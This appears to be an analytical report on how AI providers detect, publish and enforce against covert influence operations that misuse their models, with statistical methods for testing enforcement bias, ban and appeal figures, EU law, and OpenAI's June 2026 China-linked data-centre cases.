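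OpenAI's main example is STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm that it named in its first report on influence operations, alongside Russia, China and Iran. According to GZERO Media's *Generative influence using AI to sow chaos online*, STOIC produced pro-Israel articles and comments about the war in Gaza, and posted criticism of Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party and praise for the opposition Congress party during India's elections.

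In 2025, OpenAI also reported an operation in the Philippines, an American treaty ally. It linked the accounts to the marketing company Comm&Sense and described batches of short comments that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. This was a domestic operation that favoured a government on good terms with Washington. If the tally had included that year's reports, it would have shown at least one purely domestic case for OpenAI.

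The operation "Trolling Stone" does not fit any geopolitical reading. Users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably two other countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. They ran Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and trolled the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had covered the case. The user in Pakistan worked for hire and was instructed to post 20 times a day from each fake account.

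These cases show that the two companies do not expose only adversaries' operations. Adversaries' operations may still be more likely to be found and published than those of friendly governments. OpenAI's record fits that possibility better than Anthropic's does, but it could also mean that Russia and China simply run more operations on ChatGPT.

### American operators and American parties

The most obvious absence is American operators, who appear in none of the 23 cases in the tally. Americans do run such operations. Meta removed a network in 2022 that it linked to people associated with the US military, and it had earlier removed several run by American political activists and consultants.

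There are innocent explanations. An American campaign can hire native English speakers and may have less use for a model's translations. OpenAI might ban an American consultancy under its rule against political campaigning without describing the case as covert influence. But domestic operators are also harder to spot, and a company might hesitate to accuse a political group in its own country. The published cases are not enough to determine which of these explanations is correct.

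The best-known test case is a network of at least 686 X accounts that researchers at Clemson University described in October 2024. The accounts used AI to write replies supporting Donald Trump and Republican candidates. The researchers concluded that the network first used OpenAI's models and later switched to a version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model. They did not establish who ran the network, so it may not have been American.

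None of the OpenAI reports in the tally describes this network, although the first one appeared before Clemson published. OpenAI may have detected the operation and banned the accounts but failed to report it. Or the network may have changed models before anyone at the company noticed, in which case OpenAI would have failed to detect an operation that outsiders could identify from public posts.

Left-right balance is hard to judge even among the operations that targeted Americans. The two Chinese operations of June 2026 attacked US tariffs and the spread of AI data centres, and one user asked for cartoons that showed Trump and left out Xi Jinping. But a Chinese operator who dislikes American policy will attack whoever is in the White House, and the operators weren't using these comments to ask anyone to vote for a Democrat. Coding every attack on Trump as left-wing would therefore give the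 misleading result that the exposed operations leaned left.

The remaining American examples are also hard to assign to a party. LKM's fake news sites took different sides for different readers. STOIC's messages about Gaza could appeal to voters in either party. The Russian site behind the Burke Institute ranked the United States first for sovereignty, then accused Trump of giving some of it away in Beijing. No operation in the tally was clearly devoted to electing Republicans or Democrats, so no partisan ratio can be calculated.

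### Meta's longer record

Meta has published reports of its takedowns for much longer than any AI provider. By the end of 2022 it had removed more than 200 networks from 68 countries for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and many of them targeted people in the operators' own country. These are social media cases, but they give some idea of how varied influence operations are, because Meta has users almost everywhere.

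An unofficial database, *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, lists 214 operations from April 2018 to the end of 2025. Russia leads with 36, followed by Iran with 24 and China with 15. Those three countries make up about 35% of the total, which is close to their share of Anthropic's nine cases but far below their share of OpenAI's cases. Myanmar and Mexico have ten each, and the United States has seven. Just under half of the entries are labeled domestic.

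The database lists some operations twice. For example, a Russian network that imitated European news sites appears under both September and November 2022. The database also gives inconsistent totals for the number of origin countries. The ranking by country is useful as a rough guide, but a difference of two or three operations between countries means little.

The share of Meta's entries that involve Russia, Iran and China also rose, from 8 of 45 for 2021 to 20 of 37 for 2024 and 2025. These countries may have become more active, or Meta may have become more selective about what it described after it moved from separate takedown announcements to quarterly threat reports. Either way, the fairest comparison for OpenAI is with Meta's recent years, and OpenAI's share for the three countries is still higher, at 86% against 54%.

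The difference is even larger for domestic operations, which make up about 30% of the database's entries for 2024 and 2025 but only 2 of the 23 AI cases. One plausible reason is that language models help foreign operators most, by letting them write like locals. Another is that domestic operators leave AI providers fewer location clues.

Meta's record includes several of the same actors. The database lists an MEK network in Albania in 2021, marketing firms in the UAE and Egypt in 2019, STOIC in 2024, and people connected to the Awami League in both 2018 and 2024. It also lists networks of Muslim Brotherhood affiliates, so Meta acted against both the movement and operators who were attacking it. AI providers had these precedents when they began looking beyond Russia, China and Iran.

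Four of the seven American entries concern domestic political networks, all on the right. They involved QAnon conspiracy theorists, the anti-immigration site VDARE, associates of Roger Stone, and Rally Forge, a marketing firm that worked for the conservative group Turning Point USA. The other three include a Washington public relations firm's campaign in Latin America and the network linked to the US military. A conservative could cite the absence of left-wing networks as evidence of bias, and a Meta investigator could answer that these were the networks that broke the rules, but the list alone isn't enough to decide between them.

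The ranking also depends on the measure. By known advertising spending, the United States comes first with $5.22 million and Ukraine second with $4.75 million, while Russia is eighth with $990,000. Most of the American figure comes from CLS Strategies, the firm that ran the Latin American campaign. Spending is a poor measure of harm, though, because an operation can do a lot with free accounts.

Google's figures have a similar problem because they count accounts rather than operations. In the second quarter of 2025, Google removed nearly 11,000 YouTube channels and other accounts connected to influence campaigns, including more than 7,700 linked to China and more than 2,000 linked to Russia. One large spam network can add thousands of channels to the total, while a more careful operation with a dozen convincing channels adds only those twelve. The figures also cover accounts on Google's platforms,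 so they don't show how many operators used Gemini.

As of 2025, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek had no regular series of threat reports like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that disclose their cases attract most of the scrutiny for uneven reporting, because a company that publishes nothing has no reports to compare.

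## How could skewed enforcement be measured?

A case reaches a threat report only if somebody at the provider reviews the operation, finds enough evidence to confirm it and decides to publish it. The expected number of published cases from a country is therefore a product of four numbers:

published cases = real operations × chance of review × chance of confirmation × chance of publication

Outsiders see only the published cases, so if a provider publishes six Russian cases for every Kenyan one, any of the four factors could explain the difference. The number of real operations depends on the operators, but the other three factors depend largely on the provider. For example, OpenAI has described using human investigators in "targeted efforts" to find particular kinds of harm, such as fraud. With a fixed number of investigators, targeting one kind of harm raises its chance of review and lowers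 the chance for everything else.

### How a gap can sustain itself

Suppose operators in country A run a total of 100 operations on a provider's service, and operators in country B also run 100. Investigators review 60 of the operations from A but only 10 from B, perhaps because more of them read A's language. They confirm 80% of the operations they review, so they ban 48 from A and 8 from B. The detection rates are 48% and 8%, although operators in the two countries ran the same number of operations.

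A provider's choice of which cases to publish can reveal this gap or hide it. If the provider publishes half of its cases from each country, readers see 24 from A and 4 from B. If it publishes 8 from each, its enforcement looks even-handed.

The next year, the operators replace everything they lost, and the provider again has time for 70 reviews. It divides them in proportion to past bans. Country A accounts for 48 of the 56 bans, or six-sevenths, so it gets 60 reviews and B gets 10. Investigators again ban 48 operations from A and 8 from B. If this repeated every year, the gap would never close, and each year's bans would seem to justify the next year's division of reviews.

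*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied the same problem in software that tells police where to patrol. It modelled the problem as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Police can find crimes only where they patrol, so they learn nothing about the other neighbourhood that day.

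When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols is random, and its likely values depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. An urn that started with 48 balls for A and 8 for B would probably settle at around 86% for A, and would almost never settle near 50%.

The results are more extreme when crime rates differ even slightly. If patrols find a crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from the two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the neighbourhood with more recorded incidents, but the model eventually sent all of them there.

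Reports from residents weaken this loop because they arrive whether or not the police are in the area. Outside tips are the equivalent for an AI provider. In the example with equal numbers of operations, tips that reflected the real numbers would gradually return reviews to an even split. But if three-quarters of the tips were about country A, then under the same equations three-quarters of the reviews would be about A in the long run. Ensign and colleagues assumed that reports reflect the true crime rate, and acknowledged considerable evidence that they don't. The assumption is probably even weaker for influence operations, because groups such as All Eyes on Wagner specialise in one country's operators.

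The proposed remedy is to give each police discovery less weight the more often police patrol the area where it was made. In the example, 48 bans from 60 reviews and 8 bans from 10 reviews both come to 0.8 bans per review. A provider that used this rate instead of total bans would divide its next 70 reviews equally between the countries. It would still need to conduct some reviews in every country, because a country with no reviews has no rate to compare.

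A real provider's feedback loop is probably weaker than the one in the urn model, because staff can choose to look beyond the countries where they found operations before, as several of Anthropic's nine cases suggest. But no provider publishes its number of reviews by country, so outsiders can't estimate how strong the loop is.

### Equal bans can hide unequal scrutiny

Enforcement can also be skewed when two groups receive the same number of bans. Suppose each group has 500,000 accounts, 500 of which belong to influence operations. An automated system flags 90% of the influence-operation accounts in both groups, but it also flags 1% of the innocent accounts in group A and 2% in group B.

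| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Offenders | 500 | 500 |
| Offenders flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 4,995 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 4.3% |

Most flags are wrong in both groups because offenders are rare. If human reviewers then make no mistakes, the provider bans 450 accounts in each group and its ban statistics look fair. But staff have examined the accounts of twice as many innocent people in group B, and may have read their private conversations.

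Reviewers' mistakes make this worse. If reviewers confirm every real offender but also wrongly confirm 2% of the innocent accounts they review, they ban about 100 innocent people in group A and 200 in group B. Innocent people then make up 18% of the bans in A and 31% in B.

A provider could estimate its false-positive rates fairly easily. Nearly all accounts are innocent, so the share of all accounts that the system flags and reviewers then clear is close to the false-positive rate, as long as the reviewers are reliable. Detection rates are much harder to estimate because the provider would need to know how many offenders it missed.

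### Fairness standards that conflict

There are at least three plausible ways to define equal treatment. Equal false-positive rates mean that an innocent person has the same chance of being flagged in either group. Equal detection rates mean that an offender has the same chance of being caught in either group. Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group the account belongs to.

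A provider usually can't satisfy all three if the groups have different base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that shows why. In the terms used here, it is:

false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × detection rate

If two groups have the same precision and the same detection rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 500,000 accounts, with 500 offenders in group A and 2,500 in group B. In each group, the system catches 90% of offenders and half of its flags are correct. In group A, it flags 450 offenders and 450 innocent accounts, or 0.09% of the innocent. In group B, it flags 2,250 of each, or 0.45% of the innocent. An innocent person in group B is five times as likely to be flagged, purely because more accounts in that group belong to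 operations.

The provider could instead hold the false-positive rate at 0.09% in both groups. Then 83% of the flags in group B would be correct, compared with 50% in group A, so reviewers would have good reason to trust group B flags more.

This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed how both findings could be true. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants, so a label that was equally accurate for both groups was bound to produce unequal error rates.

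*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a related result for the scores themselves. Scores can mean the same thing in both groups while innocent people average the same score in each group, and offenders do too, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly avoids this conflict by requiring scores to mean the same thing in every group but applying the equal-error requirement to the decisions based on them. A provider could do this, but by Chouldechova's equation its flags would still have different precision in groups with different base rates.

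Comparing error rates across groups is more useful for measuring skew than comparing precision. If innocent people in each group are equally likely to be flagged, and offenders are equally likely to be caught, any remaining difference in flag rates comes from the share of offenders in each group. Precision can differ because of base rates alone, so a difference in precision is weak evidence of skew.

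However, equal error rates may require a provider to act on weaker evidence for one group than for another, for instance if one country's operators hide their activity better. Many people would call that unfair too, because they would want investigators to require the same level of suspicion before reviewing any user.

### Can hit rates reveal a double standard?

Economists test for unequal standards of suspicion by comparing hit rates, the share of searches that find something. This doesn't require knowing the base rate. If investigators open reviews of Chinese users on weaker evidence than they require for French users, a larger share of the reviews of Chinese users should find nothing.

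Hit rates can be misleading, though. Suppose investigators review an account whenever they see at least a 20% chance that it belongs to an operation. Country A's operators are careless, so suspicious-looking accounts there have an 80% chance of belonging to one. Country B's operators are careful, so suspicious-looking accounts there have only a 40% chance. Reviews will succeed twice as often in A, which makes investigators look too quick to suspect people in B, even though they used the same standard for both countries.

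*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%, even though the bank applies the same threshold to both. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination means applying different thresholds to different groups, but the hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the threshold doesn't. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an example in which officers search drivers in one group when suspicion reaches 25% and in another when it reaches 30%, yet both the search rates and the hit rates suggest that the second group faces the lower threshold.

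Gaebler and Goel's solution combines the hit rate with the rate at which people in each group face the decision. Suppose that for every 100,000 users in each country, staff review 200 accounts in country A and confirm misconduct in 60, but review only 50 in country B and confirm it in 30. Staff review accounts in A more often and confirm misconduct in a smaller share of them, 30% against 60%. Both differences suggest a lower bar for reviewing accounts in A. If staff had confirmed misconduct in 140 of the 200 accounts in A, the hit rate would instead suggest a higher bar for A, and the extra reviews might simply reflect more misconduct there.

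Gaebler and Goel proved that when the two comparisons agree, their conclusion is correct, provided a condition holds. Roughly, decision-makers must find it about equally hard to tell the guilty from the innocent in both groups. The condition held approximately in their data on lending, law school and criminal justice. They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of black and Hispanic people.

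The condition may not hold for AI providers. If analysts can read Russian but rely on machine translation for Amharic, they will separate clear cases from harmless accounts much more reliably in Russian. In Gaebler and Goel's example of a failure, a bank applies the same 50% bar to two groups. In the first group, 50% receive loans and 62% of borrowers repay; in the second, the figures are 38% and 67%. Comparing either lending rates or repayment rates would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group.

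The rates also need a suitable denominator. In *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) compiled more than 60 million stops from 20 US states. To compare stop rates between groups, they had to divide by the driving-age population, which doesn't show how much or how well each group drives. For search rates, they could divide by the number of drivers stopped, and they found that officers searched 2.0% of white drivers, 3.5% of black drivers and 3.8% of Hispanic drivers. After also examining the hit rates, they concluded that officers searched black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. An AI provider knows how many accounts it has, but VPNs make it uncertain which country some of them belong to.

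Confirmation is also more subjective for influence operations than for police searches. An officer who opens a car boot either finds drugs or doesn't. A reviewer who believes that most Russian political accounts are fake may confirm more of them, which would raise the Russian hit rate and make the initial suspicion look justified. A fair comparison would need people who don't know the user's country to recheck a sample of the decisions.

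### Estimating the operations nobody found

A provider can estimate how many operations it missed by borrowing a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, return them, and count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

Suppose two teams independently search for one country's operations. One team finds 20 and the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it detects about 60% of operations. If its 30 finds are 60% of the total, there are about 50 operations:

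estimated total = (20 × 30) ÷ 12 = 50

Together the teams found 38 different operations, so an estimated 12 or so remain hidden. Numbers this small make the estimate rough, and even if every assumption holds, the real total could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to about 61. If a provider made this estimate for several countries, it could compare detection rates instead of totals.

One crucial assumption is that each team's chance of finding an operation doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. Companies violate this assumption when they share tips. Suppose the first team tells the second about six operations that the second would have missed. The second team's list grows from 30 to 36, and the overlap grows from 12 to 18. The estimated total falls to 20 × 36 ÷ 18, or 40, so the companies appear to have found 38 of 40 operations when they have found 38 of 50.

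OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan operator would count as an overlap of this kind. Two companies that follow the same outside research will also tend to find the same operations and miss the same ones. If companies share more tips about Russian operations than about Kenyan ones, the method will underestimate the number of hidden Russian operations more severely and make detection of Russian campaigns look better than it is.

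Other problems push the estimate the opposite way. The method assumes that both teams could have found every operation, but some operators use only ChatGPT and others only Claude. That would reduce the overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists and inflate the estimated total, even if both companies were very good at finding operations on their own services.

A single provider could avoid some of these problems by having two teams search its service without sharing leads. One team might start from outside tips and public posts while the other looked only at account behaviour. The provider would have to record where each lead came from and exclude any that passed between the teams.

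Reviewing a random sample of accounts would avoid the independence assumption, but it would be expensive and intrusive. With one offender per 1,000 accounts, reviewers would have to examine 20,000 accounts to find about 20 offenders. If the provider had already caught 9 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 45%, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Nearly all of the 20,000 accounts examined would belong to innocent people.

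### Testing matched cases

A paired test avoids the problem of hidden operations because the tester supplies the cases and knows which are deceptive. It can isolate the effect of a country or political party on a provider's decision, but it can't measure how many operations the provider misses in practice.

Suppose a test file describes a consultancy that asks an AI model for 40 letters from invented voters supporting a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. A second file describes the same consultancy asking for the same work for a Republican. The arguments have to change to suit the candidate, but the number of letters, the invented identities and the efforts at concealment stay the same. The tester would also need innocent pairs, such as a volunteer for each party who wants help with a letter she will sign herself. A difference between the parties in how often the deceptive files are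 flagged would indicate unequal detection, and the same difference among the innocent files would indicate unequal false-positive rates.

Country is harder to swap because it affects language, names, working hours and network addresses. If the original is a French agency posing as Kenyan citizens, the twin might be an Indian agency posing as the same Kenyan citizens. Both agencies then pretend to be somewhere they aren't. Replacing the French agency with a Kenyan one would remove the false location, which is real evidence of deception, so a lower flag rate would not prove bias. Native speakers would have to write or check each version, because clumsy translation might look suspicious.

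When a provider doesn't support a country, reviewers can close accounts there without finding any deception, so the test should record whether they found an influence operation separately from whether they closed the account. It would be simpler to begin with countries where the service is available.

The provider would run the files through its classifiers and put the flagged ones in the ordinary review queue. Reviewers should not know which cases are tests, and no reviewer should see both twins. For each file, the tester would record whether the classifiers flagged it, how long the reviewer spent on it, whether the reviewer confirmed an operation, and what penalty followed. These records would show at which step the twins were treated differently.

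Small differences require large samples. Suppose the system flags 10% of cases for one country and 15% for another. The usual formula for two separate samples gives the number needed on each side:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 686

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large if one exists. The 0.125 is the average of the two flag rates. Distinguishing a 1% false-positive rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 innocent cases per side.

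These figures treat the two sides as unrelated samples, but twins usually get the same answer, which makes real differences easier to detect. Suppose 6% of pairs produced a flag only for the second country and 1% only for the first. The flag rates would still differ by five percentage points, but the tester would need only about 220 pairs. Testing many countries requires more cases. If there is no bias, 20 comparisons at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average. A simple correction raises the number of cases needed from 686 per side to about 1,300.

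A provider could adapt its test files from old investigations, but its reviewers might recognise them. Simulated campaigns are another possible source. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social network in which AI agents play ordinary users and covert operators, run with up to 100,000 agents. The study compares each campaign with a matched run without the operators. The system also records what every agent did, so a tester would know which accounts were deceptive. However, it simulates a social media platform rather than a provider's chat logs, so someone would have to write the requests that came before each post. Invented operators may also be easier to catch than real ones.

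A good paired test of account bans depends on the provider's help. Outside researchers have tested how models answer matched political questions, but those tests don't measure how providers decide which accounts to ban. To test those decisions without the provider's cooperation, researchers would have to open fake accounts, break the provider's rules and wait for bans that might come without an explanation. At realistic flag rates, they would need thousands of accounts.

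The test would also miss any skew in where a provider chooses to search, because the tester presents every case to the provider's systems.

### What providers publish about bans and appeals

None of these methods is possible with the enforcement figures that providers publish. Anthropic discloses the most useful totals. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives figures for the second half of 2024, and *Public Data. Public Sources*, a No AI Lockout campaign page about account bans, quotes Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025.

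| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Bans therefore rose almost eightfold between the last two periods in the table, and the success rate of appeals tripled. The company may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them. It may also have counted more kinds of ban. On its 2025 pages, it attributed bans to violations of its usage policy, while on the 2026 page it also cited its terms of service and its policy on supported regions.

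That last category is especially relevant to national bias, but Anthropic's page gives no breakdown by country, language or type of violation. Influence operations are probably a tiny part of the total, since Anthropic's September 2026 report presents only nine influence cases, investigated between December 2025 and August 2026.

Successful appeals don't give a false-positive rate either. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of bans, but only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. If the people who didn't appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The real number is probably well below that, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

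Comparing appeals between countries would add another bias if appeal rates differ. Suppose a provider wrongly bans 1,000 people in each of two countries. If 30% appeal in one and 5% in the other, and every appeal succeeds, the provider will record 300 mistakes in the first country and 50 in the second. People might decide against appealing because they don't write English well, have already opened another account or don't want to draw attention to themselves.

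OpenAI publishes less about bans worldwide. The headline figures on its *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests for user data and reports of child sexual exploitation, but not total bans or appeals. OpenAI gives more detail in its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services. According to the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the data cover ChatGPT and several other services, and break down moderation actions by violation type, detection method and restriction type.

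The counting rules make the EU figures hard to use as ban statistics. OpenAI puts warnings in the same category as suspensions, and it counts removing a piece of content and closing the account as two actions. The cover letter mentions breakdowns by member state only for certain metrics, such as government orders. The report also covers only users in the EU, so it could not show whether OpenAI treats Russians differently from Americans.

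Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and includes only the parts of Claude.ai that the company considers subject to the law. Anthropic notes that the official templates don't always suit a service like Claude.

Outside rankings give AI companies little reason to publish better figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators and credits OpenAI for its regular reports on misuse. None of the indicators covers account bans or appeals, so a company can improve its grade without disclosing anything about wrongly banned users.

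### Explanations and appeals under EU law

Users in the EU have stronger rights on paper than users elsewhere, but how far these rights apply to chatbots is unsettled. Article 17 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions, including account suspensions and terminations, imposed because the service considers a user's content illegal or contrary to its terms. Article 20 gives users of online platforms an internal complaint procedure, and Article 21 lets them take a dispute to a certified outside body.

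Lawyers still have to work out whether a chatbot is a hosting service, an online platform, a search engine or some combination. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between Search and Platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users enter and the custom chatbots they build. If they are right, Article 17 should apply when OpenAI bans an EU user for running an influence operation. Article 17 would less clearly apply to a ban for connecting from an unsupported country, since that ban wouldn't depend on anything the user wrote.

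In its EU report, OpenAI acknowledges that users may challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20. Its worldwide commitment is weaker. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that OpenAI "may" notify users and give its reasons, and that it will reverse its action if their appeal succeeds.

Users who disagree with the outcome may have no other body to appeal to. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an Article 21 body that accepts disputes about suspended accounts, but only on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reported that social media platforms' internal appeals systems overturned about 30% of 165 million contested decisions. That is almost three times the success rate of appeals to Anthropic in early 2026, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the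 platform figure includes posts removed or made less visible as well as suspended accounts.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with additional obligations, including assessing and reducing risks to elections and fundamental rights. It will also have to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

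The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and whether it also covers ordinary chat is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Chat's coverage matters because a propagandist who asks ChatGPT to draft fake comments may never use search. Claude has no equivalent designation, so researchers could not compare the two companies on the same terms even if OpenAI's designation covered chat.

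### What outside access could add

Social media disclosure offers a partial model for AI providers. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) describes a public EU database to which large online platforms must send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. A similar database for AI providers would let researchers count decisions by type instead of relying on the cases that companies choose to describe. It would still omit accounts that reviewers examined and cleared, which researchers need to calculate false-positive rates and hit rates.

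Researchers with confidential access could obtain those missing numbers. Article 40(4) of the DSA lets vetted researchers request data to study risks in the EU and whether a company's measures against them are adequate. A useful request would cover the number of leads, reviews, cleared accounts and confirmed operations in each language, and the source of each lead. Researchers could then check whether reviews follow past bans, compare hit rates and remove shared tips from an overlap estimate. They could also ask the provider to run a paired test, although a right to data doesn't necessarily include a right to run experiments.

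Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to publicly available data, but bans and review decisions aren't public. Access under Article 40(4) is meant for research into risks in the EU. A study of whether OpenAI misses Russian campaigns aimed at German voters would fit that purpose well, but a study of whether the company wrongly bans political activists in Kenya would be much harder to justify.

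## Do company interests and government pressure affect which operations are exposed?

OpenAI's June 2026 report describes two campaigns, probably Chinese, that threatened the company's interests. One criticised the American data centres that OpenAI needs to grow, and accounts linked to the other claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. The report appeared while politicians and investors were already blaming China for local opposition to data centres.

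The dispute that followed mixed three questions: whether the accounts were deceptive, whether OpenAI's own interests affected its decision to publish, and whether other people used the report to discredit genuine opponents. There is strong evidence on the first question and much less on the other two.

### Were the accounts deceptive?

Users in the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign asked ChatGPT for comic strips and short comments that blamed data centres for rising prices in a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. They drew on reporting by a legitimate regional newspaper. Accounts on X that OpenAI judged to be fake then posted the results with links to real news stories.

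Much of the content was accurate or at least arguable. Several posts linked to coverage of an auction by PJM, a large American grid operator, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. The auction price hit the permitted maximum, and PJM still fell short of its reliability target.

The deception was that the Americans who seemed to be speaking were invented. The users' report on evading Facebook's detection recommended giving accounts believable daily lives, keeping backups and keeping each account's activity separate.

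The evidence for Chinese origin goes beyond language and VPNs. The same users asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write personal attacks. They also posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to criticise the country. An American group fighting a data centre would have little reason to do either.

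OpenAI thought a private contractor had produced the data-centre posts and did not claim that Beijing had ordered them. Some coverage did not make that distinction, including the headline *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026).

The "Tech and Tariffs" users did a wider range of work. They requested comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. Most of these comments accused the United States of bullying or betraying other countries. Some of their Chinese-language material harassed dissidents or repeated anti-Jewish tropes. One user told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China.

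OpenAI also linked this campaign to X accounts that had complained since late 2025 that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. This link is weaker because none of those accounts appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI relied on how they behaved. Some of them reposted material from the campaign, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. The accounts quoting that post were new and had few or no followers, and X appeared to have suspended them without OpenAI asking it to. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, but it shows less about the operators than their prompts would have. OpenAI called the claims of a data leak "entirely false". It is better placed than anyone to know whether there was a leak, but it also has an interest in denying one.

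An outside researcher later confirmed part of the data-centre case. In August 2026, X announced it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted about AI and energy. Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill said some of the posts X showed had already appeared in OpenAI's report.

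His search supports OpenAI's description of the posts and its finding that their reach was negligible. OpenAI had put the activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. He couldn't tell from the search who ran the accounts.

### Did OpenAI's interests affect what it published?

OpenAI has a lot of money at stake in this debate. Its Stargate project aims to spend $500 billion on data centres, and OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) sets a target of 10 gigawatts of American capacity by 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* identifies political opposition as an obstacle to the project and notes that Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the sites, has banned future data centres. OpenAI had also promised that its sites would not raise local electricity prices, as The Decoder's *OpenAI promises AI data centers won't raise local electricity prices* (2026) reported.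 The banned users were spreading the complaint that the industry's data centres raise those prices.

Six weeks after the threat report, the company announced a 3.2-gigawatt data centre in Georgia. Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that in August a campaign group with ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had $50 million to promote data centres.

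The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing of OpenAI's report convenient. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building data centres. X has a similar interest, since Elon Musk owns both X and AI businesses that depend on data centres.

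All threat reports are selective, but there is some reason to doubt that OpenAI would have given the same attention to an equally small campaign against, for example, wind farms. It devoted a whole report to two campaigns that almost nobody had noticed, and extended its investigation to X accounts whose main connection with the company was that they were attacking it.

However, OpenAI often publishes cases with little reach. It rated none of the five operations in its first report, in 2024, above Category Two. An OpenAI official also told reporters that the data-centre operation appeared to be the first China-linked one the company had seen using its models in that debate, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

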